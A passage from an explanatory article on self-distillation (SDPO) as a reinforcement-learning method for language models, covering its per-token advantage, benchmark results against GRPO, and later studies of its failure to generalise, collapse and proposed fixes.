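The gradient has the same form as in reinforcement learning, but with a different advantage:

- GRPO: reward of the answer − mean reward of its group
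- SDPO: log( P(v | x, f, y before t) / P(v | x, y before t) )

SDPO gives each token in an answer its own training signal, whereas GRPO gives every token the same one. SDPO's signal is positive if seeing the feedback makes the model more likely to write that token, and negative if it makes the model less likely to. SDPO also applies a signal to tokens that the model could have written but didn't.

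In the paper's small example, the task is to write a Python function that returns all numbers from 1 to n, and Qwen3-8B answers with `list(range(1, n + 1))`. The feedback is "Don't include n." Python's `range` stops just before its second argument, so the fix is to remove the `+ 1`. The teacher's probabilities are close to the student's for most of the answer but lower at the `+ 1`. If the student gave the plus sign a probability of 0.9 and the teacher gave it 0.09, for instance, its advantage would be log 0.1, or about −2.3. GRPO would have penalised `def` and `return` as much as the `+ 1`.

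### Results on code and science questions

Hübotter and colleagues tested SDPO on 131 programming problems from LiveCodeBench v6. Qwen3-8B solved 27.9% before training, 41.2% after GRPO and 48.8% after SDPO. SDPO also reached GRPO's final score with a quarter as many generated answers. In one variant, they averaged SDPO's advantages over each answer, so that every token in an answer had the same advantage. This did worse than full SDPO but still beat GRPO, so the extra information helped even when it wasn't used to single out particular tokens.

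SDPO's advantage over GRPO was large for Qwen3-8B but small for the smallest Qwen3 models. With the older Qwen2.5 model of 1.5 billion parameters, SDPO did worse than GRPO. Combining the two methods helped the smallest Qwen3 model but slightly hurt Qwen3-8B.

They also trained models on science questions and tool use, which gave no error messages, so the teacher saw one of the model's own successful attempts instead. After five hours of training, SDPO scored 80.0% in chemistry with Olmo3, compared with 56.7% for GRPO. But GRPO did better in biology with both models (59.9% against 56.8% with Qwen3-8B) and in tool use with Olmo3 (65.0% against 62.1%).

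### Whether the teacher can use the message

SDPO assumes that the model does better once it sees the feedback, but many models don't. Hübotter and colleagues tested this assumption on the programming problems by having the teacher write answers itself before any training. They then trained a student for 60 steps with each kind of feedback. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

| What the teacher saw | Teacher before training | Student after training |
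|---|---|---|
| Error output | 32.5 | 39.9 |
| One of the model's own correct solutions | 42.4 | 42.6 |
| Both | 42.5 | 48.3 |
| Both, and the failed attempt | 39.3 | 44.5 |

Error output alone raised the score by less than five points over the 27.9% reached without feedback, so the assumption held only weakly. A student that learned from error output alone also finished slightly below GRPO's 41.2%, though GRPO had 80 steps. Much of the main result therefore depends on correct solutions the model had already found, which GRPO also uses, but more crudely. Error messages help most when no attempt has succeeded, and by default the teacher's prompt includes them only then.

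Adding the failed attempt made the teacher worse. The teacher got the same error as the original attempt 30% of the time, up from 10%. This looks like the anchoring that Verma found in small coding models.

A weak teacher can still help, because judging one token at a time is easier than writing a whole program. Hübotter and colleagues ran SDPO on one problem at a time, using problems that Qwen3-8B almost never solved. For 78% of these problems, the initial teacher never wrote a correct program. On the nine hardest, SDPO found a solution within 2,750 attempts in 53.2% of runs, compared with 41.5% for independent attempts and 35.6% for a conversation that kept the feedback in the prompt. As with AlphaProof's training on a single theorem, the resulting weights are specialised for one problem.

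### New problems

A more serious limitation of the 48.8% result is that Hübotter and colleagues trained and evaluated on the same 131 problems, although they hid half of each problem's tests during training. In *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?*, Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained on half of the problems and tested on both halves. The table shows the change in percentage points after 200 steps, averaged over four runs.

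| Model | SDPO, hidden tests of practised problems | SDPO, new problems | GRPO, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +18.4 | −2.5 | +3.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | +17.2 | −0.5 | +4.9 |
| Olmo3-7B | +16.7 | −9.9 | +2.6 |

The SDPO-trained model's programs were mostly correct, since they passed tests the model had never seen. But it improved only on the problems it had practised. Adhinarta and colleagues reproduced SDPO's lead over GRPO on practised problems after 80 training steps. With the Qwen models, GRPO overtook SDPO on those problems too after about 160 steps.

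The training set was very small, at about 65 problems, and a larger one might have made memorising less rewarding. But training with GRPO on the same problems did improve the model's performance on new ones.

They also checked whether SDPO's updates point in a useful direction. A small step raises the success rate on new problems if it has a positive cosine similarity with the gradient of that rate. A similarity of 1 means the two point in the same direction, and −1 means they point in opposite directions. For Qwen3-8B, the similarity was +0.12 for GRPO's update and −0.17 for SDPO's. SDPO's updates were also almost identical from one run to the next, while GRPO's varied a lot. Self-distillation therefore provides the steady signal it is meant to provide, but for this model the signal points slightly away from better performance on new problems.

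Training on one science subject with SDPO also lowered the average score on the other subjects and tool use by 7.1 to 16.6 points, while training with GRPO raised it by about one point.

### A better teacher that makes the student worse

Part of the problem may be the loss itself. *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger* (Agrawal, Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad, 2026) proves that a small step on SDPO's loss can lower the student's reward even when the teacher has a higher average reward than the student. The paper's example has three possible answers, with rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0. The numbers below are illustrative.

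| | Excellent (1) | Mediocre (0.5) | Bad (0) | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student | 5% | 75% | 20% | 0.425 |
| Teacher | 50% | 5% | 45% | 0.525 |
| Student after a step on SDPO's loss | 7.4% | 67.2% | 25.5% | 0.410 |
| Student after a step on the alternative loss | 9.5% | 68% | 22.5% | 0.435 |

An idealised step on SDPO's loss multiplies each of the student's probabilities by (teacher's probability / student's probability)^η, where the step size η is 0.1 here, and then rescales them so they sum to 1. The mediocre answer loses the most probability, because the teacher gives it a much lower probability than the student does. Most of the lost probability goes to the bad answer, because the student already wrote it four times as often as the excellent one.

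The alternative is *forward cross-entropy*, which sums −(teacher's probability) × log(student's probability) over all tokens. A small step on this loss mixes the two distributions, here 90% student and 10% teacher, so the average reward moves a tenth of the way to the teacher's. If the student matched the teacher exactly, its average reward would be 0.525 under either loss. But in SDPO the teacher changes as the student does, so the student may never reach that point. Hübotter and colleagues used a symmetric version of their loss in practice, and the proof covers that too.

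Agrawal and colleagues also fix a problem with how SDPO assigns credit. SDPO compares the student and teacher at each position but doesn't account for how an early token led to later trouble. If a program's first line uses a method that is too slow, the teacher's probabilities may differ from the student's only at the loop twenty lines later. Their method, DistIL, also penalises early tokens for differences that appear further on. Its approach is named after DAgger, a 2011 method in which a learner acts and an expert shows what it would have done in each situation. In the distributional version, the expert supplies probabilities instead of a single action.

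On LiveCodeBench, DistIL scored 48.2%, SDPO 46.7% and GRPO 40.5%. This test followed SDPO's set-up, so it doesn't show improvement on new problems either. A maths experiment gives better evidence of that. The training set was 738 very hard problems, and the teacher saw the reference solutions. The model learned nothing under GRPO because there were no successful attempts to reward. With a Qwen3 model of 4 billion parameters, DistIL scored 3.8 points higher than the next-best method on AIME 2025, whose problems were not in the training set. However, AIME has only 30 questions, and the experiment didn't test learning from error messages because the feedback was a full solution.

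### Hints that the model will not have later

A different loss can't help when the feedback contains something that the question doesn't. In the Python example, the question never says to leave out n, so the student can only learn to do so as a habit, which would be wrong the next time someone wants n included. *DemoPSD* (2026) describes a proof that a student, whatever its size, can never fully match a teacher that has hidden information, and that trying to match it pushes the student to memorise links between questions and their answers. The paper also reports that SDPO's performance peaks early and then declines.

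The student can also learn the teacher's confidence without having the information that justifies it. Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, counted words such as "wait", "maybe" and "check" in a 7-billion-parameter model's maths answers. The model used about 183 of them per answer on its own, and about 9 when it could see a full solution. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on 800 of its correct answers. Its score on AIME 2024 fell from 54.8% to 51.0% when it had written those answers without help, and to 20.2% when it had written them with the solution in view.

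SDPO had a similar effect on this model, lowering its AIME score by about 40% when the teacher received full solutions. The score fell less when the teacher received less of the solution. An error message reveals even less, so it may do less harm, but Kim and colleagues did not test that.

Other groups have seen outright failures in maths and reasoning. *Rebellious Student* (2026) reports that SDPO drove the score of the untuned version of Qwen3-8B to zero within 20 steps. In *CEPO* (2026), SDPO left models worse than before training on four of five benchmarks, as did on-policy self-distillation (OPSD), a related method whose teacher receives a reference solution instead of an error message.

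Even OPSD's successes may owe little to the solutions shown to the teacher. In the original method, the teacher reasons at length before answering and the student doesn't. Adhinarta and colleagues gave the teacher the solution to a different problem as a placebo. After training, the student, Qwen3-8B with its long-reasoning mode off, averaged 33.2% on three maths competitions, compared with 33.1% when the teacher saw the right solution and 44.6% when it saw none. When the teacher didn't reason at length either, the scores were all close to the untrained model's 19.3%. The student had learned to reason at length but gained nothing measurable from the solutions.

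Robert and Qader's (2026) review of self-distillation for maths, *One Symptom, Three Levers*, identifies the main failure as collapse, in which the model gradually loses ways of reasoning. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) shows how this can happen in a toy problem with two equally good groups of answers. The model starts out slightly more likely to produce answers from one group, so most of its correct samples come from that group. Those samples become the teacher's hints, which make the model even more likely to produce such answers, until the other group disappears. GRPO with a penalty for drifting from the starting model kept both groups.

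Most of these failures come from models with 14 billion parameters or fewer. SDPO's lead on practised problems grew with model size. A larger model may also make better use of feedback on new problems, but Qwen3-14B did not.

In *I-SDPO*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) propose using self-distillation only when every attempt at a problem fails, because GRPO then has no training signal. In those cases, the model learns from a teacher with extra information. Otherwise, it learns from the verdicts alone. As the model improves, it fails every attempt on fewer problems, so the teacher's influence fades without a set schedule.
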